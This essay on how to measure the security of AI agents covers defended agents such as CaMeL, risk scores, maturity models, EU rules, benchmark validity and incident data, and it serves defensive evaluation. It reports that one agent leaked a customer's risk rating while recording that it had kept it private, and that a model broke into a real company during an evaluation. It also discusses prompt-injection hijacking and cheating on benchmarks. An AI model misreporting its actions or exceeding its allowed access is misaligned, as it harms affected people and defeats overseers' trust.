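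Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. Narisetty and colleagues cite its developers' finding that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, with no successful injections within its threat model. *SecureClaw* (2026) also recorded no successful attacks on CaMeL, in 629 attempts, but found that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 (61%) for the competing system that the paper introduces. The SecureClaw team adapted CaMeL's code for the comparison and had an interest in the result, so the 30% figure may understate what CaMeL can do.

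Enforcement also takes more computing. In its developers' tests, CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. For agents that operate a screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a design based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens. A design based on a system called FIDES added 29.6 times as many because it sent the planning model the full history at every step.

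A buyer needs security and usefulness figures from the same test, with the same model and settings. Otherwise a developer could report security measured under strict rules and usefulness measured under loose ones, and no customer would get both the reported security and the reported usefulness.

### Unsafe action rate and privilege-escalation distance

Some measures apply to the whole agent from the start. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, defines the unsafe action rate as the share of test scenarios in which the agent violates its policy:

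unsafe action rate = scenarios with at least one violation ÷ all scenarios

Testers can calculate this from a log of the agent's actions. Blocked requests shouldn't count as violations, so the log has to record which actions the system carried out.

The violation rate per scenario can be much higher than the rate per action. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions in each of 100 scenarios and commits one violation in each of ten scenarios. Its unsafe action rate, counted per scenario, is 10%, although 99.8% of its 5,000 actions followed the policy. The 99.8% would offer little reassurance if each violation sent out a contract.

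Dehghantanha's privilege-escalation distance instead describes how the system is built. An assessor draws a map of which components can influence which others, then counts the steps on the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

privilege-escalation distance = minimum number of steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action

In the company's system, one path has three steps: an email can influence the model, the model can send a request to the monitor, and the monitor can allow the mail tool to act. If anyone on the internet can give the exposed server a privileged command, an attack through the server takes one step. The distance for the whole system is therefore one, the length of the shorter path, which correctly directs attention to the server.

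The measure counts steps without considering how hard they are. Three weak checks would score better than one strong one. Assessors could instead give each step a length of −ln *p*, where *p* is an attacker's chance of getting past it. If the steps are independent, the shortest path is then the one most likely to succeed:

model route: −ln 0.02 − ln 0.10 ≈ 6.2

server route: −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0

Even this version leaves out the number of routes. A company with ten independent servers, each with a 5% chance of a break-in, would have the same distance as a company with one such server, but its chance of at least one break-in would be about 40%.

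### Scoring task success and data leakage separately

A single end-to-end test can still produce a misleading score if it combines different kinds of success. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes scored task success and data leakage separately in a joint test of three unnamed models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes the test's 12 office, customer-service and personal tasks. None involved an attacker, so the test measured reliability rather than security, but the scoring method would work for both.

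In one task, an assistant had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting included a private remark about suing the company. Separate sets of criteria covered whether the assistant did both jobs correctly and whether it kept the remark from the other company. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times with each model.

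These are Singapore's results for the six tasks it designed:

| Model | Runs with the task fully correct | Runs with data handled fully safely | Runs with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 100% | 58.3% |
| C | 50.0% | 55.0% | 23.3% |

The third column can't be calculated from the first two. For Model C, they would allow any figure from 5% to 50%, by the same reasoning that gave the bounds for the company's system. Testers have to count the runs that succeeded in both respects.

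In a customer-service task, a pushy customer demanded confidential details about a supplier. Models A and C failed at least one safety criterion in each of Singapore's runs, but a test of task success alone would have given them full marks because they met every correctness criterion.

The opposite mistake is to credit an agent with protecting data that it never had a chance to leak. An agent that fails to send an email can't leak a secret in that email. The institutes marked safety criteria as not applicable in such cases and reported how often this happened. In Korea's runs of its own six tasks, 19.1% of Model C's safety criteria were not applicable, and its safety score of 80.2% was based on the rest.

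Graders also had to look at what the agents did rather than what they claimed. In a refund task, one agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk rating, revealed it anyway, and then recorded that it had kept the rating private.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the distinction. On the same six tasks, Model B was fully correct in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's. Both institutes graded the results with the same model, so the gap probably reflects differences in the tools, the simulated users and the software around the agents.

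### RiskRubric's composite score

RiskRubric, a rating system from the industry non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, combines different qualities into one score. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes the first version, which graded more than 40 models from A to F. It tested each model with over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial prompts.

In June 2026, the Alliance announced a second version that would also rate MCP servers and whole agents. Catteddu explains in *RiskRubric Updates* (2026) that rating only models had left much of the exposure to attack unmeasured. The new version replaces the category for vendor reputation with one called excessive agency, which covers whether a system stays within its assigned limits.

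| Category | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | – |
| Excessive agency | – | 16% |

The Alliance also plans to adjust the scoring for each type of product. If the final score is simply a weighted average, a system that scores zero for security and 100 for everything else would get 80 out of 100. This case is extreme, because a system with no security would probably also score badly on privacy and excessive agency. But a more ordinary product could still make up for weak security with good documentation, even though documentation doesn't stop attackers.

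A change in the weights can also look like an improvement in the product. A system with 50 for security and 90 in every other category would score 80 under the old weights and 82 under the new ones. Buyers can avoid both problems by reading the category grades and setting a minimum for security.

The security figures depend on the attacks used to produce them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases scores on the impact, likelihood and success rates of attacks, so a scanner that uses stronger attacks could give the same product a lower score. RiskRubric will have several independent organisations run scanners, and will add a confidence index based on how many of them contributed to a score. More scanners should catch more flaws, but if they all use fixed lists of attacks, they could all give a high score and miss flaws that an adaptive attacker would find.

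## Judging security by how a system was built

A buyer can also judge a system by how its supplier built it, without attacking it. Suppose the supplier of the mail-reading agent can show that its engineers wrote a threat model, gave the agent only the permissions it needed and reviewed every change to its code. The company buying it then has some reason to expect fewer weaknesses. This kind of confidence is called assurance, and BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (May 2026) argues for relying on it.

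### BIML's argument

BIML argues that managers can't make an AI system secure by choosing whichever one scores highest on a security benchmark, because benchmarks already fail at the easier job of measuring what a model can do. Their tasks tend to be narrow, and a good score may reflect memorization or cheating.

Security is harder to measure than ability because it is an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system rather than to any single part. For instance, the company's model and its monitor could each do well in separate tests, and neither test would reveal a path that bypasses the monitor.

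BIML therefore advises buyers to manage risk through good assurance. It thinks a change like the one software security went through will "probably" work for AI, but it doesn't expect that change to produce a security meter.

The argument is convincing against a single permanent score, but weaker against measurement in general. A badly designed test can still produce some useful results. If a stranger's email makes the agent send out a file during a test, the leak is real regardless of what the model memorised in training. Attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also differed by a factor of ten on the same benchmark, which a company choosing between them would want to know. BIML's point about emergence is a reason to test the whole system, which some testers already do.

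Others had called for assurance earlier. Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) announced a programme to assess an AI system's particular risks and then work out which protections the system needs. Trail of Bits, a security firm, was selling the programme.

### The comparison with 1998

BIML compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on buffer overflows and penetration testing. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than fits, and an attacker can use the excess to take control of the program. Penetration testers attacked finished programs from outside and reported what worked. BIML thinks AI security is at the same early stage today, with its focus on prompt injection and on red teaming, in which people play the attacker.

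Over the following decades, software engineers added ways of looking inside the program and then at the organisation that wrote it.

| Method | What assessors examine | Example for the mail-reading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | The finished system, from outside | Send the agent hostile emails |
| Code analysis | The source code | Check whether the mail connector passes unchecked text to a command |
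| Architectural risk analysis | The design, and which parts trust which | Ask why the component that reads strangers' mail can also send files |
| Surveys of practice | What the supplier's staff routinely do | Find out whether anyone reviews a new tool before release |

Architectural risk analysis can find a problem before anyone exploits it. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues at BIML applied it to machine learning in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020). They worked from a diagram of a generic learning system and asked what could go wrong in each component. McGraw later put the total at 78 risks, and McGraw and Farrow discuss a newer BIML list of 81 for language models in *Security Risks of Using Large Language Models* (2024). These lists help designers, but the number of risks doesn't show how likely or serious each one is in a particular product.

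The comparison with 1998 has limits. Nobody can yet read a model's weights line by line, as a reviewer reads source code, so code analysis covers only the software around the model. Many programming languages also prevent buffer overflows by automatically checking the size of a memory block, but engineers have found no equivalent that makes a language model separate instructions from data.

The history can also support the opposite lesson. According to an article in SC Magazine UK, early tools for analysing web application code often missed flaws that appeared only when somebody used the running program. The article argues that the industry understood those flaws only after live testing became common, and that AI security now needs more realistic attacks. EchoLeak fits this lesson better, since proving that leak took a real email. Software security also never stopped using penetration tests.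 In Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023), a survey of 130 firms, 87.7% hired outside penetration testers.

### Training data

BIML's most immediate advice is to clean up "WHAT piles", its name for masses of training data. Unlike an ordinary program, a model gets its behaviour largely from data, so a flaw in the data can become a flaw in the model. McGraw (2021), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, calls data the most important aspect of machine learning security.

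Confidential data is one reason for this. A model trained on private documents retains some of their content, and attackers can extract it by asking ordinary questions. Bad data is another reason. McGraw told CSO, a magazine for security managers, that poisoning and pollution differ only in intent. Poisoned data is meant to mislead the model, while polluted data is wrong without being planted.

To clean a dataset, a developer would record where each item came from, remove passwords and private details, and look for signs of tampering. But according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), developers usually evaluate their training data only superficially because there is so much of it, and customers learn little about how it was collected or cleaned. BIML attributed more than a quarter of the risks on its language model list to this lack of visibility.

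The company with the mail-reading agent therefore can't check a rented model's training data. It can check the shared files that the agent searches and any examples it used to train the model further. But even perfect training data would not stop prompt injection, since the hostile email arrives after training.

### How the Building Security In Maturity Model works

BIML's example of judging the process is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running study of what companies do to make their software secure. A maturity model is a scale for rating organisations, not an AI model. McGraw explains on his web page *BSIMM* that he co-wrote the first study in 2009 and stayed directly involved until the ninth edition, so he has a personal stake in the method that BIML recommends. The security company Black Duck now runs BSIMM and sells the assessments.

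The BSIMM catalogue lists activities that assessors have seen in real companies, such as making code review mandatory for all projects. It has 128 entries, according to Black Duck's *The standard for AppSec maturity*. BSIMM14 grouped activities into 12 practices, including training, code review and penetration testing.

*Infiltrating Security into Development*, a 2021 paper by Weir, Migues and colleagues, some of whom ran the study, describes how consultants assess a company. They hold about 20 interviews with the company's software security group and with staff whose work the group affects. They record which activities the company carries out and produce a scorecard that compares it with similar firms. The assessment takes about a month of one consultant's time.

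The basic data is thus a list of yes-or-no answers. If *aⱼ* is 1 when the company carries out activity *j* and 0 when it doesn't, then

activities observed = a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₂₈

A company with 48 activities might learn that most of its competitors review designs before coding while it doesn't, which helps it plan next year's budget. The comparison works only among similar firms. An article on BSIMM in Security Magazine warns against comparing a healthcare company with an insurer, because their laws, customers and risks differ.

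BSIMM also assigns each activity to one of three levels based on how often assessors observe it. A rare activity therefore counts as more advanced, whether or not it prevents more attacks. In BSIMM14, Black Duck changed the levels of five activities, including identifying the open-source code in a firm's products, because more firms had adopted them.

The latest edition, BSIMM16, covers 111 organisations with about 91,200 applications. Black Duck (2026) reports that AI had become the main influence on the organisations' security priorities. For example, 12% more organisations were ranking risks to decide where they could safely use AI-written code. This reflects a change in how companies produce software, but is little evidence of whether their own AI agents can be hijacked. A year earlier, Black Duck found that most participants had not yet defined the new ways AI exposed them to attack.

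Such trends should be interpreted carefully because the participating firms change. Between the 13th and 14th editions, 23 of the 130 firms left and 23 others joined. An activity can become more common because the new firms already did it, even if no existing member improved.

### Whether higher scores mean fewer breaches

BSIMM measures which security activities companies carry out, not whether their software resists attack. For example, an assessor records that a firm hires penetration testers, but not how many of them broke in. Black Duck describes the study as a guide to "what's proven to work", but supports this with how many companies do each activity, not with figures on flaws or breaches.

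According to Redmond Channel Partner (2009), the study's founders began by interviewing nine companies from a list of 35 whose software security programmes they considered the most successful in the world. Because the selection rested on the founders' own judgement of success, it can't also serve as evidence that the companies' activities caused that success.

The nearest evidence comes from American healthcare. Weir and colleagues cite two studies by Kwon and Johnson, one of which used data from 2,386 healthcare organisations. Organisations that invested in security before an incident had fewer security failures, and went longer before the next breach, than those that invested in response to one. BSIMM's activities are all proactive, so these findings give some support to the idea behind it. But Kwon and Johnson didn't compare organisations with high and low BSIMM scores, and good management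 may explain both the early investment and the fewer breaches.

There is also an argument for waiting until attacks happen and then responding. Weir and colleagues mention a mathematical model by Barth and others in which a defender who reacts to attacks does about as well as one who prepares for them, provided the defender learns from all past attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest. The defender must also be able to survive the early attacks, so this approach suits a company whose agent occasionally misfiles mail better than one whose agent could send out every contract in an afternoon.

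A proper test of whether BSIMM's activities improve security would be hard to run. Large banks probably carry out many of the activities and also attract many attackers, so a simple comparison between companies could make the activities look harmful. Researchers could avoid this by following the same companies over time and having the same outside testers attack their software, with the same budget, before and after each new activity. The existing data would not be enough. When Weir and colleagues analysed it, only 70 of the 211 companies had been assessed more than once. The data also doesn't record when a company adopted an activity, and confidentiality agreements prevent outside researchers from seeing it.

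Evidence about a single practice can be much stronger than evidence about a total score. In the LiteLLM compromise, specifying exact versions clearly protected users of the official server package, but a maturity score would count that practice as one of more than a hundred items.

### What failed attacks can prove

Testing and assurance both run into the same logical problem. To call a system secure is to make a claim about every attack open to some attacker:

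secure within budget *B* = the policy holds for every attack that *B* allows

One successful attack refutes the claim. Any number of failed attacks leaves it unproved, because the next one might work.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that if no observation can show that a system is secure, then none can refute the claim that a protective measure is *necessary* for security. Suppose a consultant insists that every AI agent needs a filter for planted instructions. Disproving this would require an agent that has no filter and is known to be secure. An unfiltered agent that nobody has hijacked isn't enough, because it may only have been lucky. Herley argues that recommended measures therefore accumulate, since new attacks can add to the list but no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary.

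This is a bigger problem for people who write checklists than for testers, because the next attacker could at least overturn a test result. BSIMM avoids the problem as long as it only describes what firms do. But a buyer who treats a long list of activities as a sign of secure software is relying on claims that nobody has tested in a way that could disprove them.

Narrower claims can be tested, however. If the policy tolerates misfiled mail, the mail sorter that can only choose a label is secure without a filter, so the consultant is wrong under that policy. Testers can also remove one protection from a copy of an agent and repeat the same attacks. If just as many attacks succeed with the protection as without it, the protection did nothing against them. Herley's argument still applies to attacks that nobody included in the threat model, and those may matter most.

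Failed attacks do count for something, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that its agent is well built or badly built. It hires testers who would break a well-built agent 2% of the time and a badly built one 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent is well built becomes

if the testers fail: (0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 71%

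if the testers succeed: (0.5 × 0.02) ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 3%

If the testers break the agent, the company can be nearly certain that it was badly built, but if they fail, the chance that it was well built rises only from 50% to 71%. With better testers, who break badly built agents 95% of the time, a failure would raise that chance to about 95%.

The company can use what it knows about how the supplier works to set the starting probability in this calculation. If it already believed, after a review of the design and code, that the agent was 80% likely to be well built, the original testers' failure would raise that to about 91%. Assurance and testing therefore support each other. But the starting figure is hard to choose. Someone who has read the agent's design can give reasons for 80%, but nobody can base a figure on a BSIMM score until somebody establishes how scores relate to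 breaches.

### Two maturity models for AI security

Several organisations have now written maturity models for AI. Cochran (2026), in *AI Security Maturity Model eBook*, presents one for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The Cloud Security Alliance published another, *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026). Unlike BSIMM, both describe what an organisation ought to do at each stage.

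| | SANS Institute | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | How an organisation protects, uses and governs AI | The security programme that protects an organisation's AI |
| Structure | Three pillars, five stages | Twelve categories, five levels |
| Using AI for security work | 30% of the default score | Mostly excluded |
| Treatment of evidence | Undocumented claims score at most 2 out of 5 | A companion document lists the evidence to examine |
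| Quickest self-assessment | About 10 minutes | About 30 minutes |

The SANS score mixes the two meanings of AI security. Its "Protect" pillar concerns attacks on the organisation's AI, while its "Utilize" pillar concerns the use of AI to detect threats and respond to them. Suppose a company scores 2 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 3 for Govern. With the default weights, the overall score is

0.35 × 2 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.35 × 3 = 3.25

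SANS caps the overall result at one stage above the weakest pillar, which lowers it to 3 here. That is still one stage above the company's result for protecting AI, partly because the company is good at something else, so a buyer should ask for the Protect score alone.

The Cloud Security Alliance is more careful, stating that its model does not answer whether a particular AI project is secure and referring that question to a separate catalogue of controls. Its assessors look for a few indicators at each level, such as a register of approved AI models, and treat each as a sign that the organisation has probably reached that level. The Alliance also advises most organisations against aiming for the top level in most categories, because the extra cost often exceeds the reduction in risk.

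The Alliance released its model before the indicators had gone through public review, according to Mogull (2026) in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*. The overall structure had already drawn more than 600 public comments.

Both models let organisations score themselves, which encourages overly optimistic scores. SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026) has 15 questions and tells users to score themselves no higher than 2 if they can't point to a document, policy or metric. That rule still relies on the same people to be honest about their documents. BSIMM's outside interviewers are an improvement, though they too rely largely on what staff tell them.

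AI makes self-assessment harder because many organisations don't know which AI tools their employees use. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* cites survey data in which 90% of organisations claimed visibility of their AI, while 59% confirmed or suspected that staff were using AI tools without approval. Cycode proposes that organisations back every claim with a named record that a particular person can produce within one working day. A company that claims to know all its agent's tools, for instance, should be able to export a dated list of them. The rule is sensible, although Cycode sells software that produces such records.

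Documents can show that a process exists without showing that it works. The SANS Institute maintains that a 30-person company with evidence for Stage 2 has stronger security than a large enterprise that claims Stage 3 without any. The small company is easier to check but not necessarily harder to break into, since the large one may have the controls it claims but keep poor records. The mail-reading agent's owner could have an approved policy, a complete register of tools and a rehearsed incident plan, and still lose its contracts to one email.

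Cycode also describes a model from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, that comes closer to assessing the product itself. It places each use of AI on a grid of nine types of use and five levels of oversight. Some combinations carry a warning not to deploy. The grid could show a company that its oversight is too weak for an agent that runs code, even if the same oversight would be enough for a simple assistant. But it still rates only the oversight, so other tests are needed to measure how well the agent resists attack.

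### What European rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against specific kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. The article does not set a maximum attack success rate or specify what resources an attacker is assumed to have. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that adequate ones did not exist when the law passed.

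Article 13 goes a little further towards measurement by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested it. Without an agreed unit, one provider could comply by reporting an attack success rate and another by describing its controls, and customers could not compare the security of the two systems.

Most ordinary office agents fall outside these duties. The company's agent would probably come under them if it also screened job applicants, since the Act treats recruitment as high-risk. The duties were originally due to apply to such uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

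ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that ETSI announced in January 2026, deals mainly with controls. It sets out 13 principles for AI systems from design to disposal, including threat modelling, data protection and staff training. One principle requires developers to put a system through a security assessment before releasing it, and the standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills. It sets no pass mark, so a buyer whose supplier follows the standard still has to ask who attacked the system, for how long and with what success.

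## What a sound measure would need

A buyer needs to know whether a test measured security, as well as who attacked the system, for how long and with what success. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the property the test is named for. A test can lack construct validity even if the testers ran it correctly.

AgentHarm, a benchmark of agent safety, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025. The small Llama-3.1-8B scored best on AgentHarm but second-worst on InjecAgent, which tests resistance to planted instructions. The two benchmarks test different behaviours, so both may be sound, but a buyer who treated either as a general safety score could choose the wrong model.

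Psychologists developed ways to check construct validity for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of them to AI. Convergent validity requires that tests of the same property broadly agree, and discriminant validity requires that a test not mainly reflect something else, such as general ability. Predictive validity, or how well a score predicts what happens in real use, is the hardest to establish for security.

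### The Oxford review of benchmarks

Most designers of language model benchmarks do little to establish that their tests are valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the Oxford Internet Institute, started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and screening by a language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts checked the remaining articles by hand, kept 445, and recorded how each defined, tested and scored its subject.

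Only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Although 78.2% defined what they were measuring, nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

More than a quarter of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed include tasks chosen because they were easy to obtain. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle harder ones. Similarly, a system's score on a security test built from whatever attack texts are public doesn't predict how it will handle other attacks.

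These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read only 46 of the articles, and their agreement was moderate. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish outside conferences, including most of the security results that AI developers report. But even if the percentages were far off, statistical testing would still be uncommon.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. Designers should define the property, measure only that property, choose representative tasks and explain the limits of any reused material. They should also check whether models have already seen the tasks, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors and justify the claim that the test is valid. This is good advice for security tests too, but a security measure must also account for an attacker who changes tactics and a supplier who changes the product, which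 the checklist doesn't cover.

### The property, the system and the attacker

A security report should first state the property tested and the policy that defines a violation. Otherwise, readers may mistake one kind of event for another. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) distinguishes between hostile text that changes a model's response, hostile text that changes an agent's plan or action, and an attack that causes real, verifiable damage. Suppose 100 attacks change the response 20 times, make the agent request a forbidden transfer eight times and extract a file once. A tester could honestly report an attack success rate of 20%, 8% or 1%. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found similar variety in published work, including a success rate that counts any malicious record that enters an agent's memory, even if the agent never acts on it.

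The report also has to identify the exact system, including the model and tool versions, permissions and safeguards. This stops readers from applying the result to a different product. For example, the 0% hijacking rate that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 applied only to coding. When the model operated a screen, the rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

Without a threat model and an attacker budget, readers can mistake a weak attack for a strong defence. Stating the budget isn't enough, because some attackers use it badly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a failed attack is informative only if the attacker would have been more likely to succeed against a worse system. If testers would break 90% of badly built systems and 85% of well-built ones, their failure to break a system lowers the odds that it is badly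 built by only a third. Testers can check their own ability by attacking a deliberately weakened copy with the same budget. If they can't break that either, their failure against the real system is poor evidence of security.

### The evidence and the people who produce it

Each part of the system needs evidence suited to it, as the evidence sufficiency principle requires, and the report has to list any untested parts so that readers don't assume they are safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34% specified which risks they left out. Graders also need checking. If a grader wrongly reports a breach in 2% of safe runs, a perfectly secure agent will have a measured attack success rate of 2%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that a grader may make more errors on one system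 than another, which can distort a comparison between them.

A sound measure needs repeated runs, reported with their uncertainty, because a system can pass a single run by luck. Kaur calculates that testers need 299 roughly independent trials without a failure to rule out a 1% failure rate at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a 0.1% rate would take about 3,000.

The report should also give the worst results separately, because an average can hide them. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate for each type of request by how common that type is in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common, so by this calculation they would lead to about six times as many failures. The method makes sense for ordinary users but not for attackers, who will use whatever works, however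 rare it is.

Testers have to measure a system's usefulness under the same settings as its security, or an agent that refuses everything will score highest. Wang, Han and colleagues found a related flaw in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. Its main score gives no direct credit for recognising safe behaviour, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Designers can catch such flaws by scoring a few useless strategies before they release a benchmark.

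A test also needs protection against cheating, because a high score may come from training on the test or breaking into the grader. The isolation and canaries proposed by Abdelnabi and colleagues help to prevent this. The result should expire on a fixed date, or sooner if the supplier changes the model, adds a tool or loosens a permission. Otherwise, buyers may rely on it after the product or the known attacks have changed.

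Finally, testers need both access and independence. Outsiders who can't see the source code or logs may miss a flaw that the supplier's staff would find, but the staff have a reason to publish only the tests that went well. The best arrangement is probably an outside team with a fixed fee, the same access as the staff and a plan published in advance. Kaur points to medicine, where early drug approvals treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide led to a requirement for larger trials with plans registered in advance.

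### Whether better scores go with fewer compromises

A test could meet all of these requirements and still not predict which systems attackers will compromise. For AI agents, nobody appears to have shown that systems with better security scores suffer fewer real compromises. Wang, Han and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with three outside measures, but those measures were also tests, which they describe as stand-ins for real harm. Ordinary computer security also has this problem. Companies widely use commercial security ratings, yet *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) notes that the meaning and validity of those ratings remain in dispute.

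Some connection between an agent's security score and its record of real incidents seems likely, since an attacker who can't hijack an agent can't use it to steal files. But the connection could be weak. A company that trusts a high-scoring agent may give it more access, which makes it a more attractive target. Attackers may also ignore the agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred cheaper methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on models. An insecure agent could therefore have a clean record because attackers had easier options.

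### What the incident records contain

The most relevant collection of incidents is probably *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for which Kumar, HN and colleagues gathered 487 public records of events disclosed since 2022 and checked whether each had harmed a real party.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack outside a test | 110 | 92 |
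| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported by researchers or the supplier | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Only 92 records describe real attacks that caused harm, which is very few for comparing many products over several years. EchoLeak, which has no known victims, isn't among them. A record can also represent either one victim or a campaign with thousands.

Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates or rank suppliers. It doesn't show how many agents were in use without incident. For 390 of the records, the sources contain no information on how the safeguards performed, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked.

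Larger collections are less suitable because they cover AI harms of every kind. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but its entries on agents include attacks by AI as well as attacks on AI. In one attack by AI, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems during a security evaluation.

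Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, checked a ranking of AI security risks by about 29 practitioners against 6,639 records they had labelled. Of these records, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities, where an entry doesn't mean that anyone exploited the flaw. The practitioners' ranking and the ranking from the records agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Either ranking could be wrong, so expert opinion can't replace data on real compromises.

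### How reporting and exposure distort the counts

An incident has to pass five filters to reach a public database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and report it, and then the people who run the database must find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the incidents reaching each filter passed it, only about 3% of all incidents would enter the database.

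Reported incidents are not a random sample. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) explains that databases rely on media coverage and therefore overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, adds that public attention and a company's investment in detection both raise the number of reports. A company that invests more in detection may therefore appear less secure than one that invests less.

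Exposure distorts the counts as well, because a busy agent gives attackers more opportunities:

reported compromises = outside messages × compromises per message × share reported

Suppose company A's agent reads a million outside messages a year, attackers compromise it 10 times, and 8 of those compromises become public. Company B's agent reads 200,000 messages and is also compromised 10 times, but only 2 become public. Attackers compromise B's agent five times as often per message, yet A has four times as many reported incidents. Dividing reported incidents by messages gives 8 per million for A and 10 per million for B, while the true rates are 10 and 50 per million.

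Better reporting would help, but Pustozerova and colleagues find no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and it requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short to uncover an attack that builds up slowly.

### A study of predictive validity

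To find out whether scores predict compromises, researchers would have to follow companies from the day of the test instead of collecting incidents afterwards. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) is a small precedent from ordinary computer security. It scored the exposure of 15 organisations and compared their incidents before and after changes to their controls. Incidents fell, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and 15 organisations are too few to test a score for AI agents.

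A larger study could recruit thousands of companies that use agents for similar work. Independent testers would score each company's agent, including its tools and permissions, using the same attacks and budget for every company. The researchers would then count compromises for a year and repeat the test whenever a company changed its agent. If the testers found a serious flaw, they would have to tell the company, and the researchers would use the agent's new score from the date of the repair.

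Companies differ in how well they detect attacks, so the researchers couldn't rely on the companies' own reports. Instead, the researchers could place the same fake contracts and passwords in every system and watch for their use outside it. Investigators who didn't know the scores would decide whether each use resulted from a compromise through the agent. This method would miss thieves who took only genuine files, but it would give every company a similar chance of detecting a theft.

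The analysis would also have to account for the number of outside messages each agent reads, the value of its data, and the company's size and industry. A score would have predictive validity if adding it to those facts improved predictions for companies left out of the original analysis.

Compromises are rare, so the study would have to be large. Suppose attackers compromise 2% of low-scoring agents and 1% of high-scoring ones each year. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of companies needed in each group is about

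7.84 × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

If only a third of compromises became known, each group would need about 7,000 companies. An insurer or a large software supplier might have that many customers, but university researchers probably wouldn't have access to that many companies.

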